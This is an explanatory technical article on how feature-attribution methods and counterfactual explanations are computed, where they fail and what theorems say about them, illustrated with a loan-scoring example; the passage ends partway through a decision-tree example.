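# Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations: how they fail, what they cost to compute, and why their outputs can surprise

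## How feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are computed

Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations are two ways of explaining the output of a machine-learning model. A training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, often millions of them, until its outputs fit a collection of past examples. The resulting model can be accurate, but nobody can tell from those numbers why it rejected a particular loan application. A feature attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Both are post-hoc explanations, meaning that someone computes them for a finished model without making the model itself easier to read. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, justify this approach by noting that a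 simple model is its own best explanation, whereas a complex one needs a simpler model to explain it.

These methods treat a model as a function f that takes the values of n features and returns an output. A feature is one input, such as an income, a pixel or a word. The output is usually a number, such as a credit score or the probability that a photograph contains a cat. When a model returns a decision such as "refuse", the methods mostly work on the score behind it. Some methods require only running f on inputs and observing the outputs. Others also require derivatives of f, which are quick to compute for neural networks but useless for decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps.

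Local explanations cover a single decision, and global explanations cover a whole model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, tie this difference to two kinds of trust: trust in a prediction that someone is about to act on, and trust in a model that someone is about to deploy. A feature can be the main influence on one decision and hardly matter across the population, so neither kind of explanation can replace the other.

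### One refused loan

Take a bank whose model uses two features, income and debt, both in thousands:

score = 0.5 × income − debt

The bank approves applications that score 10 or more. An applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10 scores 15 − 10 = 5, so the bank refuses the loan. The average applicant, with an income of 40 and a debt of 8, scores 12.

Lundberg and Lee show that for a linear model like this one, if the features are independent, each feature's attribution is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. Income's attribution is 0.5 × (30 − 40) = −5 and debt's is −1 × (10 − 8) = −2. These sum to −7, the difference between the model's output for this applicant, 5, and its average output, 12.

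A counterfactual explanation uses the same numbers to show which changes would have led to an approval. Raising income from 30 to 40 with debt held at 10, or lowering debt from 10 to 5 with income held at 30, gives a score of 10 and an approval.

The attribution explains why the applicant scored 7 points below the average, while the counterfactual shows what would have had to differ for an approval. The attribution does not depend on the approval threshold. If the bank raised the threshold from 10 to 14, the attributions would still be −5 and −2, but the applicant would need 18 thousand more income or 9 thousand less debt. If instead the pool of applicants changed and average income fell to 30 thousand, the attribution of income would drop to zero, but 10 thousand more income would still bring approval. The two methods can also rank features differently. Income has the larger attribution,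 but debt requires the smaller change because a thousand of debt moves the score twice as far as a thousand of income.

### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much a model's overall accuracy depends on a feature. Breiman's *Random Forests* (2001) introduced it along with a kind of model that combines the votes of many decision trees, each grown on a random part of the data. Breiman acknowledged that nobody could interpret such a forest by looking at it, so he proposed testing each tree on the examples left out of its training, with the values of one feature shuffled among them. Shuffling keeps the feature's overall spread of values but breaks its connection with everything else in the record. After every tree has voted, the analyst compares the votes with the true answers and reports the percentage increase in errors.

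In one of Breiman's examples, a random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from 16 yes-or-no votes. Shuffling the fourth vote across members tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had an error of 4.3%, about the same as a forest trained on all 16.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the idea from forests to any model. Their measure, model reliance, is a ratio:

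reliance = expected loss with the feature scrambled / expected loss with the data intact

Loss here is any measure of prediction error, and scrambling means taking the feature's value from one randomly chosen case and everything else from another. A reliance of 2 means that the loss doubles, and a reliance of 1 means that the model does not use the feature. Values below 1 are possible when, for example, a model treats a bad sign as a good one. In the loan case, the bank would need past borrowers whose repayment it knows. If the model was wrong about 8% of them with their real incomes and 16% after the bank shuffled the incomes, its reliance on income would be 2. Permutation importance needs these true outcomes, unlike the local methods below, which use only the model's own outputs. Fisher and colleagues also point out that two equally accurate models may rely on different features, so they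 compute the range of reliance over all models of a given type that predict nearly as well as a reference model.

### Gradients

For a single decision, the simplest attribution is the gradient, the list of partial derivatives of the output. Each entry is the rate at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For the loan model, the gradient is 0.5 for income and −1 for debt for every applicant, so it measures sensitivity but doesn't reflect how high or low a particular applicant's income is. A common variant multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, which gives 15 for income and −10 for debt for this applicant. These add up to the score of 5, but Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, that such a sum equals the model's output only for linear models.

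In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan trace the use of gradients for explanation to work by Baehrens and colleagues in 2010 and by Simonyan and colleagues in 2013. For an image model, the gradient has one derivative per pixel. Displaying these derivatives as an image produces a saliency map, which highlights the pixels to which the output is most sensitive. Saliency maps tend to be speckled, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many copies of the image, each with random noise added.

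A derivative describes a function at only one point. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function of one feature, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The methods below all use information from more than one point.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, fits a linear approximation to the model around the case being explained. It first represents the case as components a person can recognise, which need not be the model's own inputs. These are words for a text, each present or absent, and patches of similar pixels for an image, each shown or greyed out.

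The procedure then makes many altered copies of the case, several thousand in a typical run, by switching off a random selection of components in each. It feeds every copy to the model and records the output. Each copy z receives a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original x:

weight(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The constant σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Finally the procedure looks for a linear function g, with no more than K non-zero coefficients, that makes the weighted sum of squared errors

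Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

as small as it can. Because an exact search for the best K components would take too long, LIME first picks them with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. Those coefficients are the attributions.

In the loan case, the coefficients depend on the choice of components. If "switched off" means that a feature takes its average value, there are only four possible copies, with scores of 12 (both off), 7 (only income on), 10 (only debt on) and 5 (both on). A linear function with an intercept of 12 and coefficients of −5 for income and −2 for debt fits all four exactly. If the analyst varied income and debt directly, in thousands, the same procedure would return slopes of 0.5 and −1. Both pairs of numbers describe the model correctly, on different scales.

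Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out examples. The words with the largest coefficients in one explanation included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were labeled "Atheism". To explain the whole model, they propose showing a small set of explained cases, chosen to be representative and to overlap as little as possible.

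### Shapley values and SHAP

LIME's distance weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee looked for weights that would give the attributions properties stated in advance, and found them in a result from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley had considered players who cooperate and earn a joint payoff, and the problem of how to divide it. His solution has the players join one at a time, in every possible order, and pays each the average amount by which the payoff rises on joining. Write v(S) for the payoff that a group S earns by itself, and |S| for its size. With n players, player i receives

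φᵢ = Σ ( |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ) × ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i. The second bracket is what i adds to the group. The fraction with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only division under which the shares add up to the whole, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never adds anything gets nothing, and the shares in a sum of two games are the sums of the shares.

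SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee built on this, treats features as the players and the model's output as the payoff. For example, a two-feature AND rule outputs 1 if both features are 1, and otherwise 0. Suppose that both are 1 and that an absent feature counts as 0. Whichever feature joins first adds 0 and the other then adds 1, so each feature averages (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5 over the two orders. In the loan model, the order makes no difference, because introducing income changes the score by −5 whether it moves from 12 to 7 or from 10 to 5.

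The formula runs over every subset of features, and the number of subsets doubles with each feature added, passing a million at 20. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose procedure, therefore estimates the values by regression on a sample of subsets. It resembles LIME with one change, the weight given to a subset of size s:

weight = (n − 1) / ( C(n, s) × s × (n − s) )

Here C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, a subset of one or three gets a weight of 1/4 and a subset of two gets 1/8, so the nearly empty and nearly full subsets count most. The weight is infinite for the empty and complete subsets, so the fitted line must match the model exactly in those two cases, which forces the attributions to add up to the difference between the model's outputs there. Lundberg and Lee proved that regression over all subsets with these weights gives the Shapley values.

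Others had explained predictions this way before Lundberg and Lee. Sarpong and Commey trace the approach to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who divided the difference between a prediction and the expected output among the features and estimated the shares by sampling, and to a 2016 framework named Quantitative Input Influence. Lundberg and Lee added a common form for six existing methods: LIME, three earlier uses of Shapley values, DeepLIFT, and layer-wise relevance propagation. The last two work backwards through a neural network, splitting its output layer by layer until they reach the inputs.

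### What the output is when a feature is unknown

Shapley's formula requires v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are treated as known. Most models cannot run with inputs missing, so something must replace the unknown features. The rule for choosing the replacement is the value function, and three such rules are in general use.

The single-baseline rule takes the unknown features from one fixed reference case, x′:

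v(S) = f(x on S, x′ elsewhere)

The interventional rule draws them from the data at random, without regard to the known ones, and averages the outputs:

v(S) = average of f(x on S, X elsewhere), over all cases X

The conditional rule averages only over cases that agree with the known features:

v(S) = average of f(X), over cases X that equal x on S

To compare them on the refused loan, suppose people with higher incomes also borrow more. Applicants with an income of 30 owe 6 on average, and applicants with a debt of 10 earn 48 on average. The single baseline is a successful applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 5.

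| Value function | Nothing known | Income known | Debt known | Both known | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single baseline (50 and 5) | 20 | 10 | 15 | 5 | −10 | −5 |
| Interventional | 12 | 7 | 10 | 5 | −5 | −2 |
| Conditional | 12 | 9 | 14 | 5 | −6 | −1 |

In the conditional row, learning that the applicant owes 10 raises the expected score from 12 to 14, because people who owe that much usually earn well. Debt therefore gets a smaller negative attribution than in the interventional row, where income stays at its average whatever the debt. The model's weights are the same in all three rows.

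Researchers have disagreed almost from the start about which rule should define SHAP. Lundberg and Lee defined it by the conditional rule and used the interventional rule as an approximation, valid if the features are independent. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue on causal grounds that the interventional rule is the correct one. The inputs cause the program's output, so to find the effect of one input, one sets its value and lets the others vary as they normally do, regardless of how income and debt are related in the world. According to Sarpong and Commey, Aas and colleagues object that the interventional rule makes the model score combinations of values that never occur. The two rules generally give different results when features are correlated.

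Common software mostly follows the interventional rule. In *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) say that Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP, a faster algorithm for decision trees, both do. The term "interventional" can mislead because it refers only to intervening on the program's inputs. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) reserves the word "causal" for another variant, in which setting one feature also changes the features that depend on it in the real world.

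### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues designed for neural networks, deals with the flat stretch in their earlier example by collecting gradients all the way from a baseline to the case. The analyst picks a baseline x′, draws a straight line from it to the input x, and averages the gradient along that line. The attribution of feature i is this average multiplied by the distance the feature has travelled:

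IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point moves from the baseline to the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying this average by the feature's change of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the full change in output. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

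A sum over evenly spaced points approximates the integral. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to come within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. By completeness, the attributions should add up to the difference in outputs, and if they don't, the sum needs more points.

The baseline should represent the absence of signal, and the model's output for it should be close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues use an all-black image for image models, and for text models they use zeros in place of the numbers that encode each word. With the black baseline, the attributions for a network that grades diabetic eye disease from retinal photographs were concentrated on a few spots that looked like lesions. They were positive around the edge of each lesion and negative inside it.

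The loan model's gradient is the same everywhere, so Integrated Gradients with the average applicant as baseline again gives −5 and −2. For the AND rule, written as the product of the two features, it gives each feature 0.5 from a baseline of (0, 0), as the Shapley value does. Sarpong and Commey show that changing the baseline to (1, 0), with the same model and case, changes the attributions to 0 and 1, because only the second feature now differs from the baseline.

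Integrated Gradients does not match Shapley values for every function. One example is a function that returns the smaller of two features, with an input of (1, 3) and a baseline of (0, 0). Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the first feature is always the smaller, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire change of 1. The Shapley value assigns 0.5 to each feature, because neither can raise the minimum without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

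The integrated gradients formula is also known in economics as the Aumann–Shapley method of 1974, which divides the cost of a project among its users. The 2017 paper argued that integrated gradients is the only method that meets a short list of requirements. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to those uniqueness claims. It offers four other sets of requirements, each of which only integrated gradients meets within a specified class of methods.

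*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) notes that local scores of any of these kinds can be combined into a global explanation. Marzouk and colleagues define a global Shapley value as the average of the local values over the data. For the loan score, the signed interventional values average to zero because applicants above the mean cancel those below it, so practitioners commonly average the absolute values.

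### Searching for a counterfactual

Counterfactual explanations of automated decisions came out of a legal debate, set off by the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, over whether people have a right to an explanation when a computer makes a decision about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, argued that no such right was legally binding, and that an explanation could help the person concerned without disclosing the model's inner logic. They wanted explanations to help people understand why a decision was made, give them grounds to challenge it as mistaken (contestation), and show them what to change to get a better one (now called recourse). In their example, an applicant is refused a loan on an income of £30,000 but would have received it on £45,000.

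The underlying idea is older. Philosophers, David Lewis among them, had analysed statements about what would have happened by means of the closest possible world in which the condition holds. Wachter and colleagues turn closeness into a distance between lists of features. Given the input x and a desired output y′, they look for the x′ that minimises

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalizes missing the desired output, and the second measures distance from the original case. Wachter and colleagues ran the search with a standard training algorithm, but adjusted the input data instead of the model's weights. They started λ low and raised it until the output was close enough to the target.

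For the refused loan, distance is the unweighted sum of the changes, in thousands. At λ = 0.1, no change lowers the objective, so the applicant stays at 30 and 10. At λ = 1, the minimum is at a debt of 5.5, with a score of 9.5. At λ = 10, it is at a debt of 5.05, with a score of 9.95. As λ grows further, the debt approaches 5.

Everything turns on the distance d. Under ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest approved applicant has an income of 32 and a debt of 6, a small change to both features. The plain sum gives a single change, to debt. Wachter and colleagues recommend a third measure:

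d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical distance of feature k from its median in the data. Dividing by it makes a change count for less in a feature that varies widely among people. If the deviation were 10 for income and 2 for debt, raising income by 10 would count as 1 and cutting debt by 5 would count as 2.5, so the search would return the change in income. Summing absolute values also leaves most features unchanged.

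One experiment compared several distance measures on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from an earlier grade average, an entrance-exam score and race, coded 0 for white and 1 for black. For each of five students, the search looked for input changes that would bring the predicted grade to the average. Squared straight-line distance produced values for race such as 0.3 and −0.4. When race was restricted to 0 or 1, it produced earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4. The recommended distance, under the same restriction, left all five grade averages unchanged and altered the exam scores. For the two black students, it also changed race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race.

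This kind of search can get stuck at a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues restart it from several random positions, keep the best result, and suggest presenting the others as alternatives.

### Requirements added later

More recently, *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) states the problem without λ, as finding the change δ with the lowest cost θ(δ), on condition that the model gives the desired decision for the changed case. The cost can be a distance, or it can represent the effort the change would take in real life. Researchers have added most of the further requirements to the condition on the model's decision.

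Sparsity, meaning few changes, was among the original aims because a person can understand and act on two changes more easily than twelve. Plausibility means that the changed case should resemble cases that occur in reality. An applicant with an income of 15 and a debt of 2 scores 5.5, and the formula would approve the application at a debt of −2.5, even though debt can't be negative. One way to rule out such cases is to require every candidate counterfactual to pass an extra test that returns 1 for plausible cases and 0 for others. Diversity means providing several counterfactuals that differ from one another, so that the refused applicant learns that changing either income or debt could lead to approval and can choose between them. Artelt and colleagues cite 2020 work by Mothilal and colleagues for this aim.

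Actionability limits the search to changes that the person can make. Wachter and colleagues had already listed a feature's mutability among the things to consider. In practice, a designer fixes some features, such as age at the time of application, and lets others change in only one direction. This requirement is more relevant to recourse, where a person wants a different outcome in future, than to contestation, where they challenge the decision already made. Someone who wants to show that the bank recorded the wrong date of birth needs a counterfactual in which age changes.

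A robust counterfactual has to succeed under every model in a specified set of likely successors to the current one. If the bank raises its threshold to 11 before the applicant reapplies, cutting debt by exactly 5 still gives a score of 10, and the bank refuses again. A counterfactual robust to this change would require cutting debt by 6.

Wachter and colleagues' definition holds all other features constant, but a person who raises their income by changing jobs also changes their length of employment. In 2020, Karimi and colleagues used explicit causal models to account for such effects. Wachter and colleagues had deliberately left causal models out because they thought them hard to build, harder to explain to a lay audience, and unnecessary for someone checking their own record for errors, since one wrong entry need not imply another.

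The search method depends on the model. Gradient methods like the original one remain very popular for differentiable models. For decision trees and categorical features, developers commonly use evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate cases, alter and recombine them at random, and retain the best. Artelt and colleagues add that most methods of either kind return a change that works but don't guarantee that it is the smallest.

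## What has been proved about feature attributions

Shapley's theorem determines how to divide a payoff but not what the payoff should be, so the interventional and conditional rules can conflict when features are correlated. Many proofs about attributions start from very small examples of such conflicts.

### Two features that always agree

Consider a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second: f(x₁, x₂) = x₁. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁. Both are 1 in half of the cases and −1 in the other half, so the average output is 0. For the case x₁ = x₂ = 1, the two rules give these values:

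| Value function | Nothing known | x₁ known | x₂ known | Both known | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The rules differ only in the output they assign when x₂ alone is known. The interventional rule fixes x₂ at 1 and draws x₁ at random, so half the time it runs the model on (−1, 1), an input that never occurs. That does no harm here, but a model trained on such data has no training examples with mismatched features, so its output for them could be anything. Under the conditional rule, x₂ = 1 implies x₁ = 1, so the expected output rises to 1. The conditional rule therefore gives x₂ half the credit, even though changing x₂ alone never changes the output.

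Janzing and colleagues use the same example with values of 0 and 1, and conclude that a non-zero conditional attribution is not evidence that the model depends on the feature. They point out that Shapley's guarantee that a player who never adds anything gets nothing applies to the value function v, not the model f. Knowing x₂ adds something to v because x₂ carries information about x₁, so a non-zero attribution to x₂ doesn't contradict the guarantee.

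Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found the same effect in a linear model they fitted to records of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available features, yet conditional SHAP gave non-zero attributions to the other seven. They warn that a fairness audit could make a characteristic appear to influence a model that doesn't use it.

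They also found that conditional averages are hard to estimate in practice. The obvious method is to average the model's output over the training records that match the known features exactly, but a continuous measurement such as blood pressure rarely repeats to the last decimal. If none of a patient's values occurs in any other record, a single feature is enough to identify the patient, and whichever feature comes first in the order is assigned the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction. Averaged over all orders, the ten features then get equal attributions, whatever the model does. Including near matches avoids this, but the attributions then depend on how close a match has to be.

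Sundararajan and Najmi prefer the single-baseline rule. They proved that, under some technical conditions, it is the only method that meets two further requirements as well as Shapley's requirements on unused features, interchangeable features and sums, applied to the model itself. The first further requirement is that changing a feature's units must not change the attributions. The second is that if the output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature must never lower its attribution.

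The proof determines the formula but leaves the choice of baseline open. According to the paper, this freedom has some advantage. For example, a bank could choose a baseline with the applicant's own age, so that age gets no attribution and the explanation covers only what the applicant can change.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, call the choice between the interventional and conditional rules a catch-22. They argue against the interventional rule using a model whose third feature is always the product of the first two. If the known values are 2 and 3, the third should be 6, but the rule fills it in from other records and will almost never produce a 6. The attributions then depend on how the model behaves on inputs that did not occur in its training data. Kumar and colleagues cite work by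 Slack and colleagues, who built discriminatory models that behaved differently on such artificial inputs, so that their Kernel SHAP explanations looked fair.

Kumar and colleagues object that attributions under the conditional rule depend on which features the analyst lists. In the opening example, adding a third copy of x₁ lowers the conditional attribution of x₁ from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model's calculation is unchanged. Two auditors could therefore get different attributions for a protected characteristic just because one also listed a duplicate of it. Frye and colleagues had proposed using causal knowledge to fix this by counting only the orders in which causes are added before their effects. If x₁ causes x₂, then x₁ gets the full 1 however many copies there are. Kumar and colleagues consider the need for prior causal knowledge a significant limitation.

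Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice should depend on the purpose. Someone refused a loan needs an explanation that is true to the bank's model. To test this, they trained a logistic regression to predict defaults on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by attribution, then set up to ten of them to their average values in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much further with the interventional ranking. This was almost bound to happen, because the log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, and in a linear function a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the output falls when that feature is set to its average.

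Chen and colleagues prefer the conditional rule for scientists who want to learn about the world. It recovered more of the true causes in a simulated gene study. They also suggest using it to detect bias. They trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but conditional SHAP gave it an attribution because it is correlated with features that were. An auditor could similarly check whether a model depends on an excluded sensitive characteristic through its correlates, though Chen and colleagues concede that simpler correlation analysis would also work here.

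Both rules are still in use. Common software mostly follows the interventional rule, but the shapr package offers a broad range of conditional estimators, according to *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026). The interventional rule is the better candidate for someone who wants to know what the model itself does with an input, since it at least never credits a feature the model ignores. But even when features are independent and the two rules agree, an attribution may mislead people about what would happen if the feature changed.

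### Attributions and the effect of a change

Kumar and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The average output is 0 and the output at x = 1 is 2, so the feature's attribution there is 2. A person who saw this large positive attribution might try to raise x further, but 2 is the model's maximum, and any change to x lowers the output.

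They also consider models that multiply independent features, each with an average of 0. Unless every feature is known, the expected output is 0, so all features get the same attribution. If there are two features, with values 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets an attribution of 0.5. But raising the first feature by 1 would add 0.1 to the output, and raising the second by 1 would add 10.

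Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turned such examples into a general theorem. It covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** as described above for Integrated Gradients, the attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline average.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would get if its own function were the entire model.

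Interventional SHAP and, for suitably smooth models, Integrated Gradients have both properties. Conditional SHAP lacks this kind of linearity. In the opening example, x₁ would get 1 by itself but gets 0.5 alongside its copy. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar theorem to hold for conditional SHAP but leave it to future work because it would need a different proof.

Together the two properties determine the attribution whenever the model is a sum f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …:

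attribution of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The right-hand side compares the function's value at the case with its values at the baseline. It contains no information about whether the function is rising or falling at the case.

To make "no information" precise, Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an explanation as someone carrying out a hypothesis test. The reader sees the attribution and must decide between two claims about the model, for instance that raising the feature slightly would raise the output, or that it would lower it. Specificity is the probability that the reader keeps the first claim when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Each is taken for the worst case among all the models that fit the claim. A reader who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin has 0.5 for both. One who always rejects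 the first claim has a specificity of 0 and a sensitivity of 1. Either way the sum is 1, and the theorem is that no rule for reading the attribution can do better:

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near the case but receive the same attribution. Suppose that a feature has the value 0, the baseline is 2, and the reader wants to know what the model does between −1 and 1. The table lists the outputs of four models, which follow straight lines between the listed points:

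| Model | Output at −1 | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Output at 2 (baseline) | Attribution at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0 | 1 | −5 | 5 |

Raising the feature slightly increases model A's output, decreases model B's and leaves model C's unchanged, but the feature's attribution is 0 in all three. Models A and D are identical throughout the region of interest, but the attribution is 0 in A and 5 in D because the models differ at the baseline.

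Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, any local behaviour of a model can occur together with any attribution, for any case and any feature. Some of the baseline must lie outside the region that the reader asks about, and the class of models must be flexible enough to continue in straight lines beyond that region. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size are flexible enough.

The theorem applies directly to recourse, where a person needs to know at least whether to raise or lower a feature. It also applies to the search for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray, which a model should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the estimated survival benefit. Model A shows that a value of zero does not by itself justify that conclusion.

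The theorem concerns the worst case, so one might hope that misleading models are rare. To check this, Bilodeau and colleagues studied a family of models too simple to meet the theorem's conditions, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where n is a fixed whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They compared the sign of the attribution at x = 1 with the sign of the slope there. Write m for the average of xⁿ over the baseline, and let m lie between 1/2 and 1. If the baseline average of x is 0, as their proof assumes, then

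attribution = a(1 − m) − 1

slope = na − 1

The signs differ when a lies between 1/n and 1/(1 − m). For example, if n = 2, a = 1 and m = 0.75, the model is x² − x. At x = 1 its slope is 1, but its attribution is −0.75. The range from 1/n to 1/(1 − m) always includes the numbers from 0.5 to 2, where a standard normal variable falls about 29% of the time. The range contains only positive numbers, so its probability is below one half. The stated result is an error rate between 25% and 50%.

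### Experiments with trained networks

Networks trained on real data might still be regular enough for attributions to work. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard data sets. Five were tables (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, protein locations in cells and abalone ages) and three were image collections (handwritten digits, clothing and small colour photographs). Average accuracy on the classification tasks ranged from 80% to 100%.

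For each network, they took 20 test cases and ran the model to find the correct answers. They made 20 copies of each case, varying one feature by up to 10% of its range in either direction and keeping everything else the same. For the recourse test, they checked whether the average output was higher when the feature rose or when it fell. For the spurious-feature test, they checked whether the output varied by more than a threshold, set at the 80th percentile of the variation measured in 100 other cases. They then tried to answer both questions from the attributions alone, using 40 different cut-offs, and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate.

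SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. On the tabular data, three methods that look only at the model's behaviour near the case (gradients, SmoothGrad and a version of LIME) sometimes did much better, but in many tests they were no better than guessing. On the images, where the researchers sampled ten pixels per case, every method was near chance. Integrated Gradients generally did worse with a baseline of zeros than with each feature's minimum. Results were similar whether features were varied by 1% or 50% of their range.

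The results on tabular data are more informative than those on images, since people who look at a saliency map rarely want to know the effect of changing a single pixel. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the networks trained on some of the tabular datasets had learned nearly linear functions, for which local methods work well.

### Where the theorem stops

For linear models, attributions recover the model's behaviour. In the loan example, dividing income's attribution of −5 by the applicant's distance from the average gives the exact weight of 0.5. The theorem also does not apply to all methods. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a small enough change to a feature, the plain gradient separates models that respond from models that barely do, with a sensitivity and specificity of 1. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have no such guarantee even for tiny changes, because the baseline can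 still be far from the input.

Under the theorem, attributions might still be informative about models of a restricted kind, if someone could show that a training procedure produces only such models. Without such an assumption, the reader has no reason to believe that a particular attribution is better than a guess.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to state the question exactly and then put it to the model by running it. To find out whether a feature has any effect within a distance δ, one can sample n values in that range and see whether any of them changes the output appreciably. This never raises a false alarm. If the output cannot change faster than L per unit of the feature, the chance of detecting an effect of size ε is

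sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))ⁿ

which approaches 1 as n grows. The cost rises exponentially with the number of features that may vary together. In their example with ten watermark pixels, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect an effect more than 90% of the time. They offer this as a method with a guarantee and acknowledge that it may be quite inefficient for models with more structure.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity together do not make an attribution informative about the effect of changing a feature. The two properties are compatible, since interventional SHAP has both. Later authors have sometimes described the theorem as a conflict between requirements. Sarpong and Commey write that it shows no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, and Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, report it as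 a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist.

Suppose two features are so strongly correlated that retraining a model with a different random seed can reverse which one it relies on more. Caraker and colleagues proved that no ranking of features by their importance to the whole model can then be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, where complete means only that it puts every pair of features in order. A ranking that stays the same after retraining would contradict one of the models, so a faithful ranking has to change. Caraker and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a programming language that verifies each logical step.

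The attributions differ in this situation because the models differ, not because SHAP makes an error. For gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another to correct the remaining errors, Caraker and colleagues derive how large the difference can be. In their simplified model, the feature that the first tree picks gets 1 / (1 − ρ²) times the attribution of its twin, where ρ is the correlation between them. At a correlation of 0.9, the ratio is more than five. They recommend averaging attributions over many retrained models and reporting interchangeable features as tied.

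*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 result by Günther and colleagues that local attributions are informative only about sufficiently simple models. For complex functions, SHAP values can be uninformative even if the features do not interact, because the values may change abruptly from one case to the next. Explanations tend to be informative where one can identify a region in which they hardly vary. The paper therefore proposes cards that would give the reader several SHAP explanations and show how stable they are.

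### A decisive feature that scores zero

Huang and Marques-Silva use logic to examine whether the features with high attribution scores are the ones that determine the prediction. Their paper *Explainability is Not a Game* describes a hypothetical college that uses a decision tree to predict how many extra-curricular activities a student will take up. The tree uses three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether they come from an urban household, and whether their field of study is humanities, arts or sciences.

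| Student | Humanities | Arts | Sciences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honours, urban or not | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Not honours, not urban | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Not honours, urban | 0 | 7 | 0 |

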